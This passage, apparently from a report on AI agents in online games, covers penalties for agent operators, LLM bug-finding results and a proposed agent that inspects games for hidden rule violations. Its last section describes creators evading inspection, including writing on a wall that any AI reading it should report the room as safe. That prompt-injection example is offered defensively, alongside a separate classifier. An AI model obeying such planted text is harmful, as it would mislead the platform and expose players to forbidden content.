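| Warning | The player will remember it | A notice to the operator, who must correct the agent |
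| Three-day suspension | Losing access is unpleasant | Suspension until the agent passes a test |
| Account ban | A new account is hard to get | A ban on the operator and all of their copies |

If an operator (the person or company that runs an agent) runs 200 copies and a platform bans one, the other 199 can carry on with the same fault. Stopping all 200 makes sense because the software is identical, though it would be unfair to ban human players merely for resembling an offender. The test before the copies return should include the situation that caused the problem and many variations on it, so that the operator can't pass just by blocking one sentence.

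A platform could also require operators to register their agents and pay a deposit, which it would keep after serious violations. It could visibly label registered agents and block them from children's chat. Platforms have published little about how they would punish agents, so these replacements are untested proposals.

Rules requiring agents to register would work best on operators who cooperate. To find unregistered agents, a platform could look for accounts that play around the clock or move in identical ways. Some flagged accounts would belong to people, including disabled players who use software to control a game, so a platform should ask for more evidence before banning anyone.

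### How well do agents find bugs?

Several teams have tested agents as inspectors, but mainly to find bugs. The agent in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* found 15 bugs in two commercial games, compared with nine for the best earlier automated method. It runs in eight game-testing operations.

Maniar and Banatt of Riot Games built a harder test of what agents notice. They made two versions of each of 48 quests, one with a planted bug and one without. The bugs included missing objects, wrong directions and characters who looked out of place. An agent tried to finish each quest and reported anything that seemed wrong. Another language model, which could read the game's code and the list of planted bugs, then judged the reports.

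| Model | Planted bugs found | Reports judged correct | Other real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 (65%) | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 (65%) | 89.3% | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 (54%) | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 (44%) | 91.7% | 3 |

The high precision would suit a moderation team, because people would waste little time on false reports. But even the best agents missed about a third of the planted bugs, although they knew which quest to play and where to start. An agent inspecting a world for hidden content would not have that guidance.

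A violation may also be harder to notice than a bug. The agents looked for bugs by comparing what happened with what should have happened. A game that recreates a real massacre can work exactly as its creator intended, so an inspector would have to know about the massacre and judge the game against the platform's rules.

### How an agent could look for hidden violations

Roblox said in July 2026 that it would release a playtesting agent over the coming months to help creators find bugs. No platform appears to have announced an agent that explores whole games to find hidden violations. The method below is therefore a proposal, though its parts exist.

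The platform would open a private copy of Harbour Run and let the agent play. One part of the system would choose where to go, and another would check what appeared against the rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that developers can build these two parts separately. Separating them would make it easier to find the cause of a mistake. If the agent never entered the cellar, developers would need to improve its exploration. If it went in but didn't flag the posters, they would need to improve the classifier.

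Developers can improve exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching new places instead of for winning. In one study in the same survey, two cooperating agents covered more of a 3D game than a single agent did. A platform could also give agents different personalities. For example, an inspector told to act like a bored vandal might sound the foghorn seven times. When Maniar and Banatt told one agent to win by conquest and another to avoid needless conflict, the agents took different routes and completed different quests.

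The usual measure of exploration is coverage:

coverage = states reached / all states that players could reach

The second number is harder to get, because a list made from the agent's own visits leaves out every room it never found. The platform can do better by counting the branches in the game's scripts, which are the alternative paths the code can take. If the scripts contain 400 branches and the agent triggers 340, it has covered 85% of them, and software can list the other 60. If one of those opens the cellar after 50 parcels, the platform can set the parcel count to 50 and let the agent in.

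This works for handmade games and for games written by AI, but not for worlds that a model generates during play, because those worlds have no branches to list. An agent could still play hundreds of sessions in one to estimate how often something harmful appears.

Cost need not stop a platform from trying this. A typical attempt to complete Maniar and Banatt's game cost $0.69 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model. At that price, an agent could play all 70,000 early Build games once for about $48,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $350,000 for people to play each for 15 minutes. With GPT-6 Astra, at $13.60 a game, it would cost about $950,000. Simple Build games should take less work than Maniar and Banatt's game, but a thorough search for hidden rooms would take more.

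Repeat inspections could be cheaper still. Maniar and Banatt turned one successful run into a script that completed the game again in under eight minutes without a language model. A platform could run such a script after each update to check that a known route still looked the same, though the script would not explore anything new.

### What an inspecting agent would miss

Some harm depends on other players. An agent alone in Harbour Run would not see three boats trap a fourth, and it could not predict every drawing players might make. Live moderation would still have to handle both.

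A dishonest creator could also hide violations during inspection. A script might keep the cellar shut until a certain date, or open it only for particular accounts. Testing with ordinary-looking accounts and false dates would help, and so would checking which branches of the code never ran. But a creator can load the forbidden posters from an image ID supplied only after the test, so the cellar would look empty even if inspectors got it open.

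Creators could try to deceive the agent, for example by writing on the cellar wall that any AI reading the sign should report the room as safe. Mian and colleagues identify instructions hidden in a game's text as an unsolved security problem for AI characters, and an inspector that reads signs could have the same weakness. A separate classifier that sees only the pictures and cannot change the agent's report would give the platform a second chance to catch the posters.
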